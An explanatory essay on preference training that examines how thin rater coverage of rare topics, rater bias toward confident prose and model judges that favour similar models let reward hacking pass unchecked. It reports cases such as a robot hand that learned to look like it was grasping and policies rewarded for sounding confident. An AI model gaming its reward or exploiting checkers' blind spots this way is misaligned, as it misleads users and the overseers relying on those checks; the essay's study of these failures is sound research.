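# Sparse human feedback on rare facts and topics, and how preference training can exploit it

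## How preference training works, and the argument about rare cases

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no special tendency to answer questions well or truthfully. Preference training is meant to add that tendency. People, or programs that stand in for them, judge the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers of the sort the judges favoured. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the familiar chat assistants have gone through some version of it.

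Human judgements cost money, and the people paid to judge answers, called raters, can't judge everything. They see few questions about rare facts and specialist topics, and they often see only part of what a long task leads to. If their mistakes in these cases enter the training signal, training may reward an answer only because nobody caught the error in it. Whether this happens is an empirical question with several parts, which are hard to tell apart without some understanding of how preference training works.

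### From comparisons to a reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT is old, but it is a good example because the company published the numbers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers by preference. OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the rankings, contractors compared between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

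So at that last stage something other than a person has to do the judging. This is the job of the reward model, a language model whose final layer puts out a single number instead of words. Developers fit it to the raters' choices with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B):

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

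If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either one (50%). A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

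Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater picks the second answer. The label records only which answer won, so a reward model fitted to it might pick up on the name, the greater length, or the cautious closing advice. A rater who had never followed South African politics could have made the same choice based on manner alone. As Lambert points out in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

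### What training does with the reward

The model under training is called the policy in this literature, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Developers train it to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new policy, old policy)

The second term is the KL penalty, named for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is there partly to keep the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

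This objective has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. If we call the distribution on the right-hand side the target, the objective for any one prompt equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the target. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the policy equals the target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the old policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They note that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, however unlikely that answer was under the old policy.

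To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone asks when a village church was built, and the old policy makes up a date 10% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores every answer the same except the made-up date, which it overrates by one point. With β at 0.5, the made-up date's probability is multiplied by about 7.4 before normalisation and ends up at 45%. With β at 0.25, the factor is about 55 and the final probability is 86%. The old probability still matters a lot, since a false answer that began at one in a million would rise only to about one in 18,000 even with the larger factor.

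Two consequences of the formula matter for rare cases, and discussions of the subject easily miss them. An error that lifts every answer to a prompt by the same amount has no effect on the solution, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, because Z absorbs it. It is therefore not enough for a reward model to be too generous about an obscure topic in general. It has to be more generous to the bad answers than to the good ones. The other consequence is that the policy determines answers and has no say over prompts. Training cannot make it drift towards obscure subjects. It can only make it drift towards badly checked answers on whatever subject comes up. (Conversations may be a partial exception: Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that a question-answering model trained this way has an incentive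 to steer people away from difficult topics.)

The formula gives the end point, which real training only approaches. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. If an answer is never sampled, training doesn't directly change its probability, whatever score it would have received.

Direct preference optimisation, a variant that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It aims for the same solution, so gaps in the comparisons remain. In other pipelines, a language model replaces the raters. Where a program can check answers, as it often can in mathematics and coding, an answer key or test suite replaces the reward model and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Below, "checker" means any rater, judging model, answer key or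 test suite.

Companies mostly keep secret how much human and AI preference data goes into their current systems. Lambert writes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore can't look up how many comparisons a company has on a rare disease.

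### The argument

It runs as follows.

1. Checkers are weaker on rare cases. They see fewer of them, and what they say about them is less reliable.
2. Reward models, which learn from the checkers, make larger errors on those cases, and the errors often run upwards, in favour of a bad answer.
3. Training produces the answers that benefit from these errors, and reinforces them.

If all three hold, answers that pass unchecked become more common.

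The premises are separate claims, and any of them could fail while the others stand. Take a rater who knows nothing about a subject and picks at random. Her labels slow learning down, but they do not push the policy anywhere in particular, so the first premise without the second gives noise and little else. The word that carries the weight is "upwards". One way to get there is bias. If raters who cannot check a claim go by fluency and confidence, the reward model learns to pay for fluency and confidence, and false answers can have plenty of both. (There is experimental evidence that reward models overestimate on unfamiliar topics, which a later section takes up.)

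Selecting the highest-scoring answer also tends to favour answers whose scores are too high, even when the scoring is unbiased. If ten equally good answers have independent, normally distributed scoring errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average. The gap can be far larger if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model may predict raters' choices well on held-out comparisons and still be a poor target for optimisation, because the optimised policy gives answers that were rare or absent in those comparisons.

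The third premise depends on the size of β, the number of samples, and whether anybody collects new labels during training. Training may never amplify a false answer that starts with a negligible probability, but it is more likely to amplify one that the old policy already gave a tenth of the time.

Most parts of the argument had been published by 2023. Casper and colleagues grouped the known problems of RLHF under human feedback, the reward model, the policy, and joint training of the last two, and marked each problem as either tractable within RLHF or fundamental. Under human feedback, they list as fundamental both that people fail to evaluate difficult tasks well, even with full information and extended time, and that a fixed budget forces a choice between more data and better data. Under the reward model, they list poor generalisation from correct labels. Under joint training, they write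 that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training distribution, "precisely where the policy will learn to go", and that features with overestimated rewards gradually take up more of the feedback data while underestimated ones disappear.

That is close to the whole argument, though it is in separate pieces and gives rare topics no special role. Casper and colleagues also class both of the joint-training problems as tractable. The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's own answers after some rounds of training. This should expose an overrated answer if the raters can see what is wrong with it, but whether they can do so on rare material is in dispute.

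Liu (2025) put forward the combined thesis in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* in September 2025. (This is Jing Liu, in Paris, not the Liu of the statistical survey.) Liu argues that reward models learn mostly from common situations and develop "systematic blind spots for rare edge cases", which the policy then finds and exploits. Reward hacking is the general name for getting a high score without the quality it stands for, and Liu even calls it fundamentally a failure to generalise to rare inputs.

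Liu states the thesis clearly but calls the work a position paper and reports no experiments. The proposed mechanism is that distinct circuits inside the reward model handle rare cases and get too little training. This is a hypothesis carried over from research on how language models process rare tokens (words and fragments of words). The main formula says that error on rare inputs is at most the error on common inputs plus two further terms. One term shrinks with the square root of the number of rare training examples, and the other grows with the difference between the circuits. Liu gives no proof. Even a proven bound would not show that the error is large, because a reward model with no trouble on rare inputs would also satisfy it. Liu deserves credit for putting the thesis together, but the evidence for it has to come from other work.

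Blind spots may also come from compression, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. People want many things from an answer, but a reward is one number, so very different answers must share a score. A valid proof and a fabricated one, for example, can score the same. On this account, the problem can appear even on ordinary prompts, as with padded or flattering answers, and more comparisons on rare topics would not fix it. Wang and colleagues also write that strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions of the output space that were poorly represented in the evaluator's training data. Those regions contain rare kinds of answers, which can occur even on common topics.

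### What "rare" can mean

It is easy to confuse rare topics with rare answers, and to make similar mistakes, because "rare" and "tail" have at least five different meanings in this literature.

A topic can be rare among prompts. Hardly anyone asks a chat assistant about the genealogies in the First Book of Chronicles, so hardly any comparisons deal with them. Coverage is how well the judged examples represent the prompts and answers that the reward model will later score, and it is poor for these genealogies.

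A model has little chance to learn a fact that is rare in its pretraining text. This rarity often goes together with poor coverage in the preference data, but not always. The genealogies occur in every copy of the Bible online, so they probably appear many times in the pretraining text. A burst pipe that closed a local school last week may prompt hundreds of questions and appear nowhere in that text. Liu's analogy with rare tokens blurs this distinction because it compares tokens that are scarce in pretraining text with situations that are scarce in preference data.

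An ordinary prompt can get an improbable answer, such as a tomato sauce recipe in rhyming couplets. The old probability in the formula is then tiny, and the KL penalty directly discourages such an answer.

The highest-scoring answers to a prompt form another tail, the upper tail of the reward distribution. Even the most common prompts have them. It matters whether these answers score highly because they are good or because the scoring is wrong. They also need not be improbable, and after enough training they become the model's usual answers.

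Finally, a rater may miss a result because it appears later or out of sight. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters watched a flat picture of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because this looked like grasping on the screen. This failure doesn't depend on a rare case and could happen in every trial. The same is true of a program that works on the day of the review but fails a year later.

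Evidence about one of these problems does not carry over to the others. An experiment in which heavy optimisation produces bizarre answers to everyday prompts shows little about whether raters overlook mistakes in medieval canon law. The remedies also differ. Buying comparisons on neglected topics improves coverage but does not help a rater who sees the robot hand from the wrong side.

Sparse feedback, as the term is used here, means that human judgements on some kind of case are few or uninformative. It is different from sparse reward, which in reinforcement learning means a reward that seldom arrives, such as a single score at the end of a whole answer with nothing for the steps along the way. InstructGPT was trained with this kind of reward, and a mathematics problem with an answer key has one too. Liu and colleagues add that in training on automatic checks, a passing score may itself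 be rare if the problems are hard. The mathematics problem's feedback is not sparse, though, because every answer can be checked against the key. A rater who marks every sentence of an essay on a subject she has never studied gives frequent rewards but sparse feedback, because her judgements are uninformative.

A model in *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) can quantify how uninformative a person's labels are. The person chooses the better answer with probability ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the share of the whole population that would choose it and η runs from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (full attention). Cai and Li use η to represent attentiveness, but it can represent ignorance equally well. The number of labels needed to detect a slight preference with a given confidence grows roughly with 1/η², so η = 0.2 requires about 25 times as many labels as η = 1. A topic can therefore have many comparisons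 and still have too little useful feedback.

### How thin the coverage gets

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons, each on a prompt drawn at random from what users ask. A topic that accounts for one prompt in 50,000 gets two comparisons on average. The probability that it gets none is (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000, or about 13.5%, and the probability that it gets five or more is about 5%.

One such topic hardly matters, but 10,000 of them would together make up 20% of all prompts. About 1,350 of those topics would have no comparisons at all, and these alone would account for 2.7% of prompts.

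Real prompts are distributed somewhat like this. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public site where visitors compare models, and its analysis of their prompts found 600 topic clusters. The largest held 1% of the prompts, and the others quickly fell below 0.5%. A cluster needed at least 32 prompts, so a topic with about two, like the one in the example, could not have formed its own. Meanwhile, a good deal of the judging goes to the same few things. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) grouped 400 clusters from the same platform's data into broader categories. Programming made up about 30% of the prompts, more than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings, and visitors asked how many r's are in "strawberry" 205 times, with small changes of wording.

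The calculation depends on what counts as a comparison. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers at once, and ranking four answers yields six comparisons, all on one prompt. If the 100,000 comparisons were collected this way, they would cover fewer than 17,000 prompts, and the chance that the topic never appears would rise from 13.5% to about 72%. Labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair has one right choice and raters err independently, each rater is right about 84% of the time, and a topic with two comparisons has a 30% chance that at least one is wrong. This estimate uses the average agreement across all prompts, and raters may well be less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

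Collecting more comparisons helps, but only partly. Meta collected more than a million, in 14 weekly batches, for the model in *Llama 2* (2023), ten times the number in the example. At that scale, the topic would get twenty comparisons, and the risk of getting none would almost disappear. But topics that come up once in 500,000 prompts would still get only two. Comparisons also became harder as Meta's model improved, and raters marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal. Collecting this data is expensive too. Lambert mentions about $500,000 as the price of one of the smaller contracts with a data vendor.

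A reward model may judge rare topics better than the example suggests. The example assumes random sampling, but developers can choose which comparisons to collect. Liu and colleagues review research on choosing the comparisons that would teach a reward model most, which could direct effort towards neglected topics. The example also treats each topic separately. Much of what a rater rewards, such as answering the question that was asked or admitting doubt, is the same in canon law as in cookery, and a reward model can apply what it learns from one topic to another. The reward model also began as a language model, so it may be able to use its pretraining to tell a right genealogy from a wrong one without any comparisons on Chronicles. The narrower set of topics with no comparisons and little pretraining text should cause the most concern.

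Cai and Li start from the observation that a topic rare in the data as a whole is not rare for the person who asks about it. They write that more diverse prompts may reach subjects that hired annotators do not know, while users are better placed to judge answers to their own questions. Some chat services already occasionally show users two answers and ask which is better. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and the company has little means of checking. Cai and Li's remedy is to draw the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model and see which users reliably pick the stronger model's answer. This filter catches people who click at random, but it won't catch the careful user who asked when the village church was built because she did not know.

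## What human raters and model judges miss on unfamiliar material

Like the user who asked about the village church, a hired rater often has to judge an answer she could not have given herself. Under the first premise, checkers see few such cases and judge them less reliably. Simple arithmetic makes the scarcity plausible, but the unreliability needs evidence, both about people and about the models used in their place. It also matters whether the errors are random or consistently favour one sort of answer.

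### Confident answers and the errors people miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether raters are biased towards confident answers. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, instructing them to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic in some answers and authoritative and knowledgeable in others. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked each answer for seven kinds of error, including factual ones. Since a change of tone might also change how many errors an answer contains, the researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

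| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers, 21% for answers given with no instruction, and 9% for assertive answers. These ratios only roughly estimate the share of errors that crowdworkers caught, because crowdworkers may have marked some correct answers as false, and the researchers rechecked only a subset and knew their own hypothesis. Still, only a very large bias could produce the sixfold difference between the ratios for cautious and assertive answers.

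The crowdworkers could have done better, because their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the study was a little over £13 an hour. If marking errors paid about as well as the study's other tasks, they had less than three minutes to read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is complete agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot.

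In that earlier part, a separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. These raters may have cared little about accuracy, or they may not have noticed the errors that the other group had marked. A reward model fitted to their scores would learn the same thing either way. General impressions also affected judgements of fact. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked them down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being paired with the wrong prompt does not make a product description less accurate.

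The study shows that raters overlook errors in confident prose on everyday subjects, but it does not measure whether they overlook more on rare ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with less familiar material. It used the country capitals that players of an online trivia site found hardest, so that participants would probably not know them. The 25 participants saw only the opening words of an imaginary assistant's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. Each of them did this 106 times. They relied on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when it claimed to be certain, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it hedged. A plain "The answer is" earned nearly as much trust as a claim of certainty, so a false answer can gain trust if it simply expresses no doubt.

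A confident tone is some evidence that an answer is right. Zhou and colleagues also had nine models answer 284 multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express their confidence or explain their reasoning. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32% (guessing would give 25%). If two answers are right or wrong independently at these rates, and exactly one of them is right, a rater who knows nothing about the subject and always prefers the confident answer will pick the right one about 71% of the time. Her labels would look fairly accurate, but a reward model trained on them would reward confidence whether or not the answer was right, so a policy could earn more reward by sounding more confident without learning anything.

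Real preference data shows signs of this. Zhou and colleagues found that annotators of datasets used for preference training were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score, though they could not tell whether assertiveness raised the score or good answers just seemed assertive.

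### Differences that are hidden from raters

A missed error also distorts what a reward model learns from the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an even split between two answers counts as evidence that they are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that raters may also split evenly when the answers differ a great deal but the raters lacked the time or knowledge to notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison hard "because close" and the second hard "because hidden".

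The model behind this distinction adds two terms to Bradley-Terry:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the rater's chance of picking A to her chance of picking B. In the ordinary formula, they equal the difference between the two scores. Here, the true values are those the rater would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much the difference in true values affects her choice, and the default covers whatever sways her regardless of merit, such as a familiar format or which answer comes first.

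Suppose a correct answer on canon law is worth two points more than a false one. With attention at 1 and no default, raters choose the correct answer 88% of the time. With attention at 0.1, they choose it 55% of the time, and the reward model will estimate the gap at 0.2 points instead of 2. If the false answer also has a half-point advantage because it is more fluent, raters choose the correct answer only 43% of the time, and more labels will only reinforce the wrong ranking. Without that advantage, more labels do help, but attention of 0.1 requires about 100 times as many as attention of 1, much as in Cai and Li's model of careless users.

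Xing's most surprising result is that the ranking can come out wrong even if most raters choose the better answer in every pair. Take three answers to the same question. A is correct but dense, B is fluent and subtly wrong, and C is a copy of B with one glaring extra mistake. Raters who see B and C side by side notice the mistake easily, and 75% choose B. Comparing A with either of the others takes knowledge that few raters have, so A wins only 52% of the time against each. If raters see each pair equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the answers by their overall share of wins. A wins 52% of its comparisons and B wins 61.5%, so the subtly wrong answer gets the highest score. (The numbers are invented, but Xing constructs a case of the same kind.)

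Xing proves that no method can separate value, attention and default using only the choices, without further assumptions. This weakens the earlier hope that developers could make up for thin coverage by selecting the most informative comparisons. Selection sends raters more rare prompts, but as Xing notes, it doesn't change how much attention they pay and can't substitute for it.

The evidence that real raters behave this way is indirect. In votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing finds cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Chance does not explain the extent of these cycles, and no single score can represent them. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so would differences in what visitors want from an answer. In a second dataset, people compared images or other things they could perceive directly, and the time they took to choose gave information about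 the size of the difference that their choices did not. Companies could record response times too, although a rater may decide quickly either because the better answer is obvious or because she has stopped reading.

### How raters work in practice

Contractors who rated Google's Gemini could once skip prompts that required critical expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Google told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to end this, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance. The new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing or if it contained harmful content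 that required a special consent form.

Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. The first point is fair, since a lawyer can tell whether a medical answer is well organised, and a company that reads her notes can ignore her opinion of the dosage. If the second point applies to all of these ratings, they are not used for preference training in the strict sense, but they could still do some harm as measurements. Averaging thousands of ratings removes random errors but not a general liking for confident answers, so a company that used the averages to choose between two versions of a model might choose the more confident one. This is much weaker selection than training, because there are only two candidates.

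Other raters describe similar pressures. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, written by a former rater, summarises a Guardian report in which workers complained of short deadlines, vague instructions and medical answers they were not qualified to assess. The writer also found the deadlines too short. A later section describes an experiment that deliberately gave raters time limits.

Cox's 404 Media report *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), based on internal documents and real prompts, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read ChatGPT users' conversations, summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise a set of answers. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* adds that they score four answers from 1 to 7 and are told to look especially closely at medical, legal and financial answers that give no sources. But it is much easier to see that an answer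 cites a source than to establish that the source supports it.

Eight days later, Cox (2026) published *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and saw documents, one of which indicated that the projects can include more than ten thousand people. All three said that reviewers must not use AI in their work, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described either choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. Two of the sources had worked for Mercor, a firm that recruits specialists to rate and write answers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

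Anonymous accounts like these can show that some contractors use AI to rate AI answers, and Futurism reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal on the record that the firm had caught some doing so. The accounts can't show how often it happens. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but that is not a rate, and people who approach a reporter are not a random sample. The accounts also don't show which prompts were affected or whether OpenAI threw the tainted ratings away.

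Under Cai and Li's formula, if 10% of labels are random, 5% are deliberately reversed and the other 85% come from attentive raters, the signal falls to 80% of its full strength. A developer then needs about 56% more labels to compensate, which most preference training could manage. But on a topic with only two comparisons, one rater who deliberately reverses labels can supply half the evidence, leaving too few other labels to average out the error.

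When contractors let a chatbot do their rating, their labels may be more accurate than a careless person's, but the supposedly human feedback is then a model's judgement and reflects that model's gaps in knowledge. Contractors might well turn to AI most often on the prompts they understand least. This is a guess that none of the accounts confirms, but if it is right, developers would be getting a model's judgement where they most need a human's.

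### Judges that do not know the answer

Many developers openly use a language model as the judge because it is cheap and isn't subject to fatigue. Suppose a village church dates from 1424, but the judge would answer 1524 if asked. Without an answer key, it has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to mark 1424 wrong and 1524 right. Unlike a rater who guesses, it will keep preferring the same wrong answer, so its errors don't cancel out over many samples.

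How often a wrong answer passes depends on how often the judge is also wrong and how often it makes the same mistake. As an invented example, suppose a judge passes only answers that match its own, and that when judge and policy are both wrong, they give the same answer half the time. If the judge gets 5% of questions wrong on a familiar topic, and its errors are independent of the policy's, it passes 2.5% of the policy's wrong answers. On an obscure topic where it gets 60% of questions wrong, it passes 30%. That rises to 45% if the two models tend to miss the same questions, so that the judge is wrong on 90% of those the policy misses.

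*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly, using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing among options and once in its own words. Marking the multiple-choice answers against a key gave each model's accuracy. Nine judges then decided whether the free-text answers were right, using only their own knowledge and no key.

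One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a smaller model in the same family, whose multiple-choice accuracy was 41%. It passed 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy was 51%, so it ranked the two models in the wrong order. If the smaller model was no more accurate in free text than on multiple choice, the judge passed at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers, or just over half. The same calculation for the Llama model gives about a third. A judge that passed only answers matching its own would rarely be this lenient. Qwen2.5-72B seems to have passed many doubtful answers, and to have done so more often for a model that resembled it.

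To see whether resemblance mattered in general, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of it. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would give the same answer if their errors were independent. Take two models that each get half of a set of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 25% of the questions and both pick the same wrong option on another 8%, for a total of 33%. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.4. Unlike earlier measures, which counted any two wrong answers as agreement, this one counts them only if they match. It also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of just their top choices.

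All nine model judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger judges showed less of this bias, and the scores of more capable judges followed accuracy more closely.

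Better judges might not solve the problem, because better models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. If that continues, stronger judges will be more accurate but less independent of the models they grade. The trend comes from multiple-choice tests of open models that are now well behind the frontier, and Goel and colleagues note that it is a correlation and doesn't establish a cause. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the study gives no sign that shared mistakes are concentrated there. This goes against the simplest version of the argument about rare cases, although hard questions and rare facts are different things.

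Other studies report model judges that do nearly as well as experts. One is *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, which few people could grade. Human experts graded 925 free-text answers, and a third expert was called in whenever two disagreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, matched the experts' consensus on 89.4% of answers. The experts matched each other on 90.9%, and *QuArch* concludes that the judge is suitable for the job. But the first figure measures agreement with the consensus, while the second measures agreement between two experts. When two experts disagreed, the third sided with one of them, so an average expert departed from the consensus on about 4.5% of answers, half of the 9.1% on which they disagreed. The judge departed from it on 10.6%, more than twice as often, though the comparison somewhat favours the experts because their own votes help form the consensus.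 The judge's result is still good for a specialist field, and it is hard to reconcile with a claim that model judges are useless outside common knowledge.

A high average can also hide topics on which a judge is unreliable. A judge that is right 95% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest will score 89.5% overall, almost the same as the judge in *QuArch*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven judge accuracy can bias an evaluation, and proposes estimating separately for each region how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails answers. That requires human labels in every region, and they are scarcest on the topics where the estimates would be most useful.

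### What experts, references and critiques can repair

Some companies address this problem by hiring people who know the subject. At least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering questions at the level of one about testing genetic variants linked to heart disease, and each question took about two hours on average, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. At $200 an answer, the $500,000 that Lambert mentions for a smaller data contract would buy 2,500 answers, and 100,000 answers would cost $20 million. A large AI company can afford that, and judging two answers may well take less time than writing one. Getting each prompt to the right person is harder. A genetics specialist is no better than anyone else at judging answers about canon law, and 10,000 rare topics may call for thousands of different specialists. Some of those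 specialists may also hand the work to a chatbot, as happened at Mercor.

Experts don't always agree. In *QuArch*, two experts disagreed on about one answer in eleven, even though many questions in the field have definite answers. Expert labels reduce errors caused by ignorance, but they don't remove real disagreement about what a good answer is.

A cheaper approach is to have an expert write the correct answer once and let others compare answers with it. A judge who doesn't know when the church was built can still see whether two dates match. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave a model judge the correct answers to factual questions, and the judge's grades matched a person's on 98.0% of questions with a single answer and 99.3% of those with several. References also help people. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, two of the researchers graded answers using the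 official answer and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), and the study reports that the grading was feasible without specialised legal expertise.

The same study compared these human grades with a model judge's. The judge wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, which means it passed about 3% of the wrong answers and failed 15% of the right ones. Failing right answers is the less dangerous error in rare cases, where the danger comes mainly from wrong answers that pass. But the judge tended to fail accurate answers that left out detail, so training a policy against it would encourage answers with more detail than the policy can reliably provide.

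Reference answers help model judges less when a good answer can take many forms. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had model judges grade 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, with the reference answer supplied. When incomplete answers were also accepted as a match, the judges agreed with the human grader 82% to 84% of the time. On a strict count, agreement fell to 50% for the weakest set-up and 69% for the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Polish study *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for the board that hears public procurement appeals. A model judge's grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee of experienced board members and judges.

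A reference solution may not be enough for judging legal essays. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public law exams, gives its judges a reference solution but tells them to credit a different one if it is legally sound. Deciding that requires knowledge of the law, so gaps in a judge's knowledge become a problem again. *GPBam* uses a panel of judges and cites earlier work on German exam scripts, in which pooling three models' marks improved agreement with experts by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale with a maximum of 1, provided that the judges had the full grading context.

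Pooling judges' verdicts works best when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each pass 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, a majority will pass only about 10%. If they all pass the same wrong answers, the panel still passes 20%. Goel and colleagues raise this concern about panels, since more capable models make more similar mistakes. Facts that appear on only one or two web pages might be a particularly bad case, because every model may have learned the same error from the same page.

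All these uses of references are limited by the supply of correct answers. The benchmarks start with questions that somebody has already answered, but in ordinary preference training, prompts come from users, and most have no reference answer. A developer who could write a correct answer for every rare prompt would already have the missing coverage. Search can partly solve this, because a judge that can look things up finds its own references. It should help most with facts that are rare in preference data but well documented online, like the genealogies in Chronicles, and least when few pages exist or the pages are wrong. Permission to search may also not be enough, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had it and still missed the errors.

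Another way to help raters is to show them where to look and leave the final judgement to them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring model errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code, the field the critics had trained for. This is some of the most direct evidence for the first premise, because it shows that raters had missed errors in real training data. It also suggests that model critiques could help raters find such errors.

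The critic models sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a person into rejecting sound work. Contractors paired with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. That result depends on the contractor being able to tell real bugs from false ones, which she can often do by running the code. Similarly, if a critic flags a missing generation in a genealogy, a rater can look it up. But if a critique gives a church's age as a century more than the answer does, and no record is online, the rater can only judge which model's claim seems more convincing.

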